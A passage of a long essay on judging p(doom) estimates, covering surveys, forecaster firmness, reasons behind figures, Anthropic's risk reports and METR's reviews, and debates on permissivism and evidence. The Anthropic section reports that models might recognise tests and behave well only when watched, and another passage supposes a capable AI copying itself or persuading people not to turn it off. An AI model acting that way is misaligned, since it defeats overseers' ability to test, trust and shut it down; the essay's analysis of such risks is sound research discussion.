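| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour of argument moved newcomers most, and people who had heard it before moved least, which is roughly what resilience should look like. The experts' drop comes from only two people. The wide ranges hide small changes, so some of the 54 may have moved too. Some people may also have changed their answers out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

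Confidence rose as well, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale whose top answer was "firm, unchangeable view". People whose probability went up tended to become more confident, even though they had just found out how easily they could change their minds. This can be reasonable, because someone who has now heard the main arguments can expect the next hour to move them less, just as this event had less effect on people who already knew the subject well. A second event a month later, with a speaker who thinks the risk is low, would better test whether the new confidence was justified.

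### When the charge is fair

A forecaster who says only "10%" hasn't indicated how firmly they hold that estimate, so a critic can't call it too firm until the forecaster says or does something that implies firmness. For example, the forecaster might say nothing could change their mind, or refuse to pay for research that could easily change it. Robins's p(doom) rose more than sixfold in about fourteen months, but he says his error bars are wide, so this criticism doesn't apply to him.

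Figures near 0% or 100%, unlike those in between, are firm whether or not anyone says so. By the 2p(1 − p) limit, someone at 99.999999% can expect to move by at most two millionths of a percentage point on average, however much they learn. Yampolskiy, who gives that figure, told an interviewer that one of his proofs might not be solid. If he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that checking a proof would bring him down to 99%, his figure is too firm to be consistent with that doubt.

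For figures in the middle, the best evidence that a forecaster overstated how firmly they held a number is that it has since moved. Carlsmith's estimate went from 5% to over 10% in about a year. If he had said in 2021 that another year's thought would move him by at most one point, a critic could fairly have said that he overstated his firmness, though a single miss is weak evidence of a habit. A critic can also change the wording or scale of the question. Someone who says 10% when asked for a percentage and one in a thousand when asked for odds doesn't hold 10% firmly, however sure they feel. Or the critic can ask what probability the forecaster would give if their main assumption were false. If the answer is 60%, and they admit a one in five chance that the assumption is false, their number could move a long way, and they should say so.

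Disagreement by itself is weaker evidence. Someone who has studied the opposing arguments and moved only a fraction of a point in eight weeks of debate may be right to expect that more debate would do little. They may still be too sure that their model is right. This is the more serious fault in Rosa's case, because nobody has tested a model of AI catastrophe well enough to justify her certainty.

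None of this shows that a number is too high or too low. Rosa could become as unsure as Tom and still say 10%, but her greater uncertainty should change how much she would pay for evidence and how long she would wait for it, if the danger allows waiting.

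## Numbers that do not match the stated reasons

Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe also give reasons for it, so a critic can check whether the reasons support the number. The critic lists the reasons, estimates what probability someone who accepted all of them should give, and compares that with the stated figure. The critic doesn't have to agree with the reasons, because disputing them is a separate criticism.

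Occasionally the stated reasons allow only one probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief searches six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. In a simplified version, the police guard four of the six. Anyone who has no reason to think one bust likelier than another to hold the jewel must accept a two-thirds chance that it is in a guarded one.

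The reasons people give for a p(doom) can fit a wide range of figures, but they can still rule some out. Some respondents to Field's survey agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AI. Suppose someone gives that as their only reason for a p(doom) of 0.01%. If they also think there is a 10% chance that people will one day have to turn off an AI to prevent a catastrophe, they are assuming that the attempt would fail at most one time in a thousand. They would need to explain why a very capable AI couldn't first copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone not to turn it off. A p(doom) of 1%, which allows one failure in ten, would be much easier to defend.

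### When the reasons aren't doing the work

If two people give the same reasons but one says 2% and the other says 60%, those reasons can't explain the gap, which is more than 70-fold in odds. At least one of them is relying on something they haven't mentioned. It may be a good reason, and the critic should ask for it.

A number can also contradict the forecaster's own description of it. Lina Khan described her 15% as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism.

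The critic can then ask the forecaster to suppose that one of their reasons is false. If the number stays the same, that reason may have contributed nothing, or the others may be strong enough without it. To find out which, the critic can ask the forecaster to suppose that the other reasons are false too. A forecaster who still says 30% after rejecting every reason they gave for it must have based the number on something else.

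Forecasters sometimes choose a probability before they find reasons for it. The donor who bet against Colbourn picked two probabilities because they multiplied to an estimate already made. A total that differs from the product of the forecaster's own probabilities can also be a sign of this. Starting from a hunch and then looking for reasons isn't a fault if the search could have changed the number. A critic can ask what evidence the forecaster found against the estimate, and how much it changed the number.

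### What XPT participants wrote

Participants in the XPT had to explain their forecasts in writing, and the organisers published a detailed account of these explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the forecasters weren't using quantitative models, especially for the likelihood of a bad outcome once powerful AI exists. Some told stories. In one, AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. In another, it accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In a third, it looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone.

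Stories like these show that something could happen, but not how likely it is. Among the AI experts, the middle half of estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and someone who accepted the story about cooling the planet could give either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. But they retell only three of the stories, and a forecaster who writes a weak explanation may still have good judgement.

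People often make good judgements that they can't explain. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that intuitive reasoning is hard to put into words. But the nurse's intuition deserves trust because she has seen many patients and found out what happened to them, and nobody has had that experience with AI catastrophes.

Even without that feedback, a forecaster who can't explain a number can show that it changes with the circumstances. The nurse would worry more about some patients than others, and a forecaster can give separate figures for a world with a treaty and one without, or for fast and slow AI progress. If those figures differ in ways that make sense, the forecaster probably has some view of how a catastrophe would happen, even if the written explanation was poor.

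How much a forecaster needs to explain depends on what people will do with the number. Narayanan and Kapoor say that somebody who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because others are free to decline them. A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and if it relies on a forecast, the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They therefore want forecasts to include an explanation of the process and the evidence, and they praise the XPT for providing one.

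A reader of their essay pointed out that this standard applies to them too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but leave the argument to a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they need a reason to be confident about which way a policy would move it.

### Anthropic's "low"

Reviewers have criticized Anthropic's reasoning about one risk while agreeing with its conclusion. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

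Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of that claim. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The review was fairly light and relied only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

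The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating will hold. Good safeguards might also work on the next model, but if a model is harmless because its capabilities are limited, its successor may be capable enough to cause harm. Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Someone who accepted the rating but attributed it to limited capabilities instead of safeguards would want to check it again much sooner.

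Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose you start with a 20% credence that the risk is high, and the methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk is low. If the methods would also produce that rating 80% of the time when the risk is high, it should lower your credence only to about 17%. If they would produce it just 10% of the time, your credence should fall below 3%. So a critic can show that a rating is weak evidence without knowing what the risk is.

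As part of its argument, Anthropic concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and it gives four reasons.

| Anthropic's reason | How unlikely it makes undetected misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models had | Somewhat unlikely |
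| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four reasons supports "very unlikely" by itself, but together they might. Someone who starts at even odds and hears only one reason might move to 20% if it supports "unlikely" and 35% if it supports "somewhat unlikely". On those figures, the combined probability is about 2% if the four reasons are independent. But Anthropic warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead the testers now, and earlier models could have done the same. If the first and last reasons therefore count as one, the probability is about 7%, and if all four share a flaw, it could be 20% or more.

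METR has reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's claims about AI doing research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to be very informative. Anthropic kept a "low" rating, though with less conviction, according to the same blog post. That seems right, since losing a reason should at least reduce confidence.

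### Reasons that nobody else can see

Critics can't compare a number with reasons they haven't seen. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

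In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also makes it easier to tell competent evaluators from friendly ones.

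Someone inside an AI company who states a p(doom) may, like METR, have seen results they can't describe. This is a good reason for outsiders to take the number seriously, but they can't check how well the results support it. The insider can still say how much of the number depends on confidential evidence. If the insider says "I'd say 5% from what's public and 12% from what I've seen", outsiders can work out that the confidential evidence multiplied the odds by about 2.6.

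### Ten per cent from 241 machines

The answers that Kauk collected from language models are probably an extreme case of numbers that came before the reasons given for them. The median answer from the 241 models was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers who had answered the same question. Each model also gave a short explanation, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

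Kauk thinks the models' figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written. The models don't seem to be copying the survey's result for the question they were asked, since the researchers' median answer to it was 5%. Their median was 10% for the wording about losing control of AI, and 10% is also a round number that people often quote.

The number also changed little with things that ought to affect it. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess, although at the maximum setting the upper end of their range rose by 2.7 percentage points. Newer models' figures were closer together than older models' but no higher, even though the newer models had presumably been trained on more recent text about AI's progress. More expensive models did give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple copying wouldn't explain.

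Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its estimate would still be 10%. An easier check is also possible because the raw replies are public. If the models were repeating survey figures, the replies that cite surveys might cluster more tightly around 10% than the rest.

A critic can't withhold published estimates from a forecaster who has already read them, but can ask which figures the forecaster had heard before settling on their own, and whether the reasons they now give would have led them to the same number without those figures. Giving 10% because Hinton does is legitimate as long as the forecaster says so.

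### Numbers for an audience

Stating a p(doom) can also show which side the speaker is on. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high one signals commitment to AI safety, but this is their impression, and they offer no data for it. An investor or an engineer could signal the opposite allegiance by saying zero.

One sign that a probability doesn't match the stated reasons is that it changes with the audience while the evidence stays the same. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, well below his own impression of over 50%. He has explained the gap as an allowance for other people's opinions, and someone trying to impress worried colleagues would be unlikely to choose the lower figure for official use.

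A better test is to ask questions whose honest answers might disappoint the speaker's own side. Someone worried about AI could estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months, and someone who says zero could estimate the chance if a company builds superintelligence without any safety work. People who are estimating will give very different numbers for such questions, while someone using the number to show which side they are on may repeat the same figure or refuse to answer.

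People can state a probability to show commitment to a group and still believe it. They tend to join groups whose views they share, so many of those who say 50% for this reason are presumably sincere.

### Building it anyway

Critics often judge a stated probability by what the person does. Amodei, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, and Hubinger, who puts it at 10%, both work for a company that builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. This can make it seem that they don't believe their own numbers.

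The conclusion doesn't follow, because whether to build depends on how the risk would change if the company stopped. Suppose one chief executive puts the risk at 25% if their company continues and 27% if it quits and leaves the field to less careful rivals. Another puts it at 1% if their company continues and 0.5% if it quits. If they care only about reducing the risk, the first should continue and the second should stop, even though the first has a much higher p(doom).

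Amodei's defence is of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed not to fit its warnings. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that AI can be built responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A critic could be right to dispute that, but it is a claim about rivals, not about the size of the risk.

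Whether it is consistent to build AI at a given p(doom) also depends on how much someone values a good outcome. If extinction is worth 0, a future without advanced AI is worth 1, and a future in which advanced AI goes well is worth V, then building at a 25% risk of extinction is worth it on average when 0.75 × V is more than 1, so V has to exceed about 1.33. Someone who thinks great wealth would make life only slightly better might put V at 1.1 and refuse even a 10% risk, while someone who puts V at 10 would easily accept 25%. So one person can consistently build AI while another with a lower p(doom) consistently refuses to.

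Growiec and Prettner study this choice with an economic model in which a planner acts for all of humanity. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk can't be brought to zero. The planner accepts more risk only if there is no ceiling on how good life can get as people become richer. So it is hard to defend building at a 25% risk on the benefits alone, and most of the defence has to rest on what rivals would do. A company's leaders might also have a worse motive, such as money or fame, which would be a moral failing, but their 25% could still be sincere.

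Conduct is still some evidence. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a new safety policy that drops Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own, and a draft bill that would make it very hard for the US government to block an AI system. Amodei responded by citing steps that he says hurt Anthropic commercially, such as supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, and arguing for a stronger version of it. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

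Buying computing power is little evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, since someone who believed in a race to the top would do it, and so would someone who thought AI was harmless. The costly safety steps are slightly better evidence, but Amodei notes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but believes other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

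A critic will learn more by comparing the company's conduct with its stated reason for building than with its 25% estimate. If the company builds only because quitting alone would hand the lead to its rivals, it should welcome rules that slow everyone down equally. Its conduct over the draft bill counts somewhat against that reason, though a law that binds only American companies would leave rivals elsewhere free to continue. If every serious competitor agreed to stop and the company carried on, that would show competition was never its real reason for building, but its leaders might still believe their 25% estimate.

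## Whether any number is as good as another

Someone may still say that these tests are pointless because any p(doom) is as good as any other. They may mean that the numbers are meaningless, that every coherent number is equally rational, or that nobody has enough evidence to prefer one number to another. Each claim has serious defenders, and refuting one doesn't refute the others.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

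In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord bases his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe on the expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outdoing humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a rival expert who has surveyed the same literature and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.00001%. An audience member who claims to be more expert than either then shouts out a figure over a thousand times higher than Ord's. Masrani calls all three arguments invalid because anyone can make up a number and defend it this way.

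Masrani, who works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, accepts probabilities calculated from data or simulations but objects to numbers that nothing constrains, which measure only how confident the speaker feels. On this view, a single future event has no objective probability, because nobody can repeat it and count the outcomes. Superforecasters' records don't change this, because they show only that these people are right about as often as they expect to be. A few hundred trivia questions would test the same ability without any forecasting.

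Masrani is right that stating a number isn't an argument for it. But the three numbers in the example aren't equally good. A thousand times one half is 500, and no probability can exceed 1, so the audience member is wrong. The rival expert has to defend odds of ten million to one against something that many well-informed people expect.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for single events partly on the grounds that percentages can replace a series of verbal phrases. An expert who thinks humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050 needs stronger words for Pluto, and stronger words still for the Andromeda galaxy. He also argues that good forecasters' numbers are useful. Suppose a leading forecasting team puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. An oil company that relied on the team's numbers would do better over the years than one that picked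 numbers at random. Anyone who denies that the 17% is a probability can call it a "shmrobability", he says, as long as they treat it exactly like a probability. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 was 20%.

The Cosmos Institute's essay replies that the new name is itself a concession. If the 20% is rough shorthand, people should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's survival. If it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet the standards for one, and the essay's main standard is that evidence can correct it. During the Covid pandemic, hospital data went into models that epidemiologists could check against deaths. No tested model converts laboratory findings about deceptive AI into a probability of extinction.

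Alexander's oil company example doesn't answer this, because the company would see the benefit of good forecasts, while nobody will see whether 20% was a good forecast for AI. But the essay's complaint is that such numbers are unreliable, not that they are meaningless. Someone who says 20% thinks a catastrophe is as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of five, which is clear enough for someone who says 1% to disagree. People can also use rough numbers in calculations if they check whether changing the number would change the answer. If a safety programme is worth its cost at any risk above 0.5%, it doesn't matter whether a rough 5% should have been 2% or 10%.

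Instead of using probabilities, Masrani proposes thinking up possible actions and criticizing them until one survives. Alexander had imagined a president who learns that a saucer-shaped craft is approaching the United States. The president alerts the army but not the banana plantations, because aliens seem likelier to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani says the president would reject the idea of alerting the plantations because it wouldn't accomplish anything. That criticism seems to rest on the same judgement about what aliens are likely to do. Masrani also thinks the danger from AI deserves time and money, because the case for doing nothing didn't survive criticism. That case probably would have survived if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion.

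Masrani would also rule out forecasts of anything that depends on future discoveries, which includes superintelligence but not Halley's comet. Yet XPT participants gave probabilities for AI results that nobody had achieved, and the experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters'.

### Is every coherent number equally rational?

Subjective Bayesians hold that people may start from any coherent credences, provided they update them on evidence by the rules of probability. The Cosmos Institute's essay concludes that this leaves no principled way to choose between a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50%, since both can be coherent.

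Many philosophers think rationality requires more. Roger White argued in 2005 that a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim. Philosophers call this thesis uniqueness and call those who deny it permissivists.

In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Schoenfield defends permissivism, partly with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists who have read the same books and papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and they don't all seem irrational. A defender of uniqueness could say that no two of them have exactly the same evidence, because their lives have differed. Schoenfield answers that if such small differences counted, we could hardly ever tell who was better informed. A philosopher who had shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio might then have as much relevant evidence about dinosaurs as a palaeontologist.

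She also finds uniqueness implausibly exact. It implies that there is some exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that you must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. It also implies that your evidence about elephants supports one exact probability that more than three hundred of them exist. Nobody has found general principles of reasoning that would determine such numbers.

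White's main objection is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose one pill would make you believe a claim and another would make you disbelieve it. If both beliefs are rational on your evidence, White argues, you have no reason to study the evidence rather than take a pill at random. Schoenfield replies that people have standards for weighing evidence, and that having a standard includes thinking it tends to lead to the truth. A random pill might therefore leave you with a belief that is probably false by your own standards. You can't justify those standards without relying on them, but neither can someone who thinks the evidence allows only one rational belief. Simpson (2017) thinks Schoenfield's reply fails but that another reply based on standards can work (*Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*).

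Permissivism doesn't make every number acceptable, though. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* distinguishes wide permissive cases, in which any attitude to a claim is rational, from narrow ones, in which several attitudes are rational but not all. The dinosaur example is narrow. Palaeontologists may reasonably disagree about how much volcanoes contributed to the extinction, but one who was 99% sure that human hunters caused it would be irrational. Any p(doom) is as good as another only if AI is a wide case, and the arguments for permissivism don't show that it is.

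The philosopher Thomas Kelly has pointed out another gap in White's arguments. They may show that one person can't regard two conflicting beliefs as equally good responses to their evidence, but not that two people with the same evidence must agree. If Kelly is right, Yudkowsky and a sceptic might both be rational, but neither could treat the other's number as a fair substitute for their own. Even a subjective Bayesian can say this, because someone with opinions about superintelligence, and about what would happen if somebody built it, has already narrowed down their p(doom), as the forecaster with 70% and 20% found.

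Defenders of uniqueness also ask why people would criticize one another's beliefs if conflicting beliefs can be equally rational. *Permissive metaepistemology* develops two forms of permissivism to meet challenges of this kind. The answer is fairly simple when the permitted range is narrow, because numbers outside it can still be criticized.

### Is there too little evidence to choose?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI catastrophe. They say that there is no good reference class of past cases, and that forecasters have no relevant track record to support their judgement. Several researchers have used theory to predict how much computing power AGI would need, assuming that it must do about as many calculations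 as a human brain. But they have to guess how many calculations a brain does, and their estimate wouldn't show whether people could keep control of AGI. Averaging many people's forecasts may not help either, because the forecasters may share the same biases.

Estimates based on past cases can be unreliable even when there are thousands of cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks with higher death tolls were rarer in a regular pattern. Extending the pattern until one attack kills everybody gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the death tolls in the data span about three factors of ten and the calculation extends the pattern by another seven. If the pattern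 curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to academic forecasting of AI catastrophe, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find it helpful. They largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events, but they consider the forecasts of AI catastrophe unreliable and unjustified, which they say could change.

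A forecast can fall short of that standard and still be better than another. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat all forecasts as equally good. They say that if we give any weight to the XPT's numbers, it should be to the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', though even the superforecasters' may be vast overestimates.

### Could more evidence settle it?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that the evidence may stay too weak to settle the probability, however much of it arrives. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because routine observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same answer.

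The essay contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable about people who welcome an asteroid because it might make them immortal. The essay uses these examples to illustrate the two ways of thinking, not to give a full account of what either man believes.

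Suppose there are two pictures of the future, a dangerous one with an 80% risk of catastrophe and a safe one with a 2% risk. Alice is 95% confident in the dangerous picture and Bob is 5% confident in it. Alice's p(doom) is then 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 76%, and Bob's is about 6%. According to the essay, both pictures predicted the fast progress without catastrophe that people have seen so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, so Alice and Bob keep roughly the same estimates. Another safe year would not change that, because both pictures predicted it too.

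The essay next explains why Alice and Bob might start so far apart. A common rule gives more weight to theories that are simpler to state, but how simple a theory is depends on the language used to state it. In the essay's version of the rule, each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its weight. If Bob's language needs ten more digits to describe the dangerous picture than the safe one, he will start out thinking the dangerous picture is about a thousand times less likely. Adding many moderate theories doesn't bring Alice and Bob together if switching languages lengthens the descriptions of a whole family of dangerous theories at once.

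New evidence may even widen their disagreement. Suppose a company's AI finds many unknown security flaws in software. Alice may conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning our control over it, while Bob may expect the warning to push governments to regulate in time. The essay suggests that rival camps agree beforehand on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power by itself, and on whether that event should raise or lower everyone's estimate.

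A commenter replied that everyday evidence does help decide between such views, because people who argue about doom rely on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics that others can check against the world. The commenter thought a good enough reasoner could settle the question with information available today. The commenter also argued that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still estimate their chances if they spotted a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet. The essay's author agreed about the aliens, who know how meteors work, but said that with AI the mechanism is in dispute. More data helps only if rival views predict different data, and the author thinks each view can be adjusted to fit everything seen so far.

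The essay's mathematical argument depends on the likelihood ratio staying near 1, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, experts worried about AI and sceptical experts had made very similar near-term predictions, which supports the essay. But the experts as a group had assigned about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters to four AI results that later occurred, so ordinary events did separate experts' and superforecasters' views of how fast AI would progress.

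Several modest pieces of evidence could bring Alice's and Bob's probabilities much closer. Ten independent findings that each favoured the safe picture by 2 to 1 would together favour it by about 1,000 to 1, taking Alice from 76% to 3.5% and Bob from 6% to 2%. The averaging rule also limits Bob's optimistic reading of the security flaws, since he can't be reassured both by finding them and by not finding them.

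The essay denies that p(doom) can be any number at all. However different two people's starting points are, the complexity of translating between their languages limits how far apart their probabilities can be. In this example, every mixture of the two pictures gives a probability between 2% and 80%. The essay also argues that no workable definition can fully capture a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because people might always recover later. That argument doesn't apply to everyone being dead by 2100.

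### Eleven orders of magnitude

In an earlier analysis, published in 2026, titotal plotted the individual XPT answers on a logarithmic scale. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' answers varied less, and apart from two outliers they ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For 2030, the AI experts' answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

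Part of titotal's explanation is that questions like the probability of extinction have no natural limits. If you don't know the population of Tanzania, you still know that it is below a billion and probably above ten thousand, so you can't be wrong by more than about five orders of magnitude. Nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being far too low. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also spreads answers out. If someone's estimate for each of six steps is too low by a factor of three, the product is 729 times too low.

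Trying to sound humble can cause errors in the other direction. In titotal's example, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

The superforecasters' estimates spanned eleven orders of magnitude, so many of them must have been badly wrong or were using tiny numbers loosely to mean "practically no chance". The spread doesn't show which of them were wrong, or that the truth lies in the middle. A narrow spread wouldn't have shown that they were right either, since forecasters can copy one another.

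The scale also exaggerates how much the disagreement matters for most decisions. Six of the eleven orders of magnitude could lie between one in a trillion and one in a million, and hardly any policy would depend on that difference. titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. But three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, so a government that wanted to know whether they thought the risk was above 5% would have got a fairly clear answer.

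### One forecaster's figures

Suppose Maya has twelve candidate figures for the chance that, by 2100, AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity: 0%, 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 12.4%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%. She applies the tests from the earlier sections in order.

| Test | What Maya finds | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Her 90% was for AI doing serious harm of any kind | 90% |
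| Her other probabilities | She gives superintelligence by 2100 at most 70%, and catastrophe at most 50% with it and 1% without it, so her p(doom) is at most about 35% | 50% |
| Rewording | Catastrophe seems less likely to her than two heads in a row (25%) | 30% |
| Changes of mind | She sees at least a 1 in 100 chance of being at 10% or higher by 2035, so she must be at 0.1% or higher now | 0%, 0.0001% |
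| Left-out evidence | Her 20% ignored other people's lower estimates, which she thinks should halve the odds, giving 11% | 20% |
| Steps | Her 1% came from five steps at 40% each, and taking each step as given before judging the next gives about 4% | 1% |
| Extreme values | She admits a 1 in 20 chance that her case for optimism is wrong, with a 30% risk if so, which makes at least 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Digits | She can't defend 12.4% against 10% | 12.4% |
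| Firmness | A month's study might move her by three points, so she says so | None |
| Reasons | Her reasons support at least 4% | 3% |

Her reasons are that developers will probably find a way to control superintelligence, and that governments will probably stop it if developers don't. If "probably" means 70% each time, there is a 9% chance that both fail. She suspects that governments would be weaker in a world where developers fail than she first pictured, so she settles on a 10% to 20% risk if somebody builds superintelligence. She thinks there is a 40% to 70% chance that somebody will, so her overall estimate is between 4% and 14%.

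Only 6% and 10% remain from her original list, and she can fairly say that any number between 4% and 14% is about as good as another. She could have kept some of the discarded figures by changing her other opinions. To keep 50%, for example, she could raise the chance of superintelligence to 90% and the chance that it leads to catastrophe to 55%. But she would need a reason to believe those numbers other than wanting to keep the 50%.

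Another forecaster, Omar, might put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 90% and the risk of catastrophe if it arrives at 60% to 80%. His p(doom) is between 54% and 72%, and it could pass every test in the table. Even after the tests, Maya's and Omar's ranges don't overlap, and they still disagree mostly about whether people could control a superintelligence.

### Is the useful part just "between 10% and 90%"?

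Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, thinks a p(doom) may carry only about one bit of useful information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The question is whether the figure falls between 10% and 90% or shows great confidence either way. Just over a third of his guests fall outside that range, so the answer carries a little over nine tenths of a bit. He finds it a good starting point because people's views on policy often follow from it.

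The range separates people who think the danger is a real possibility from people who think it is settled. But Shapira also treats figures like 0.1% as crazy, and another commenter objected that sanity is a property of how people form beliefs, not of the beliefs themselves. Someone with several good independent reasons for 0.1% has a better-supported estimate than someone who says 40% because it sounds moderate.

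The boundaries also fall in awkward places. Maya's range of 4% to 14% includes the lower one, so a small change in her view would move her from one group to the other. A person at 9% and a person at one in a million would both count as confident that all will be well, though only the first might support an expensive safety law. People at 11% and 89% would share the middle group, though their odds differ by a factor of about 65.

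Even the difference between 30% and 70% can change whether someone should build advanced AI. Someone who assigns extinction a value of zero, and thinks a future in which advanced AI goes well is twice as good as one without it, should build it at a 30% risk of extinction but not at 70%.
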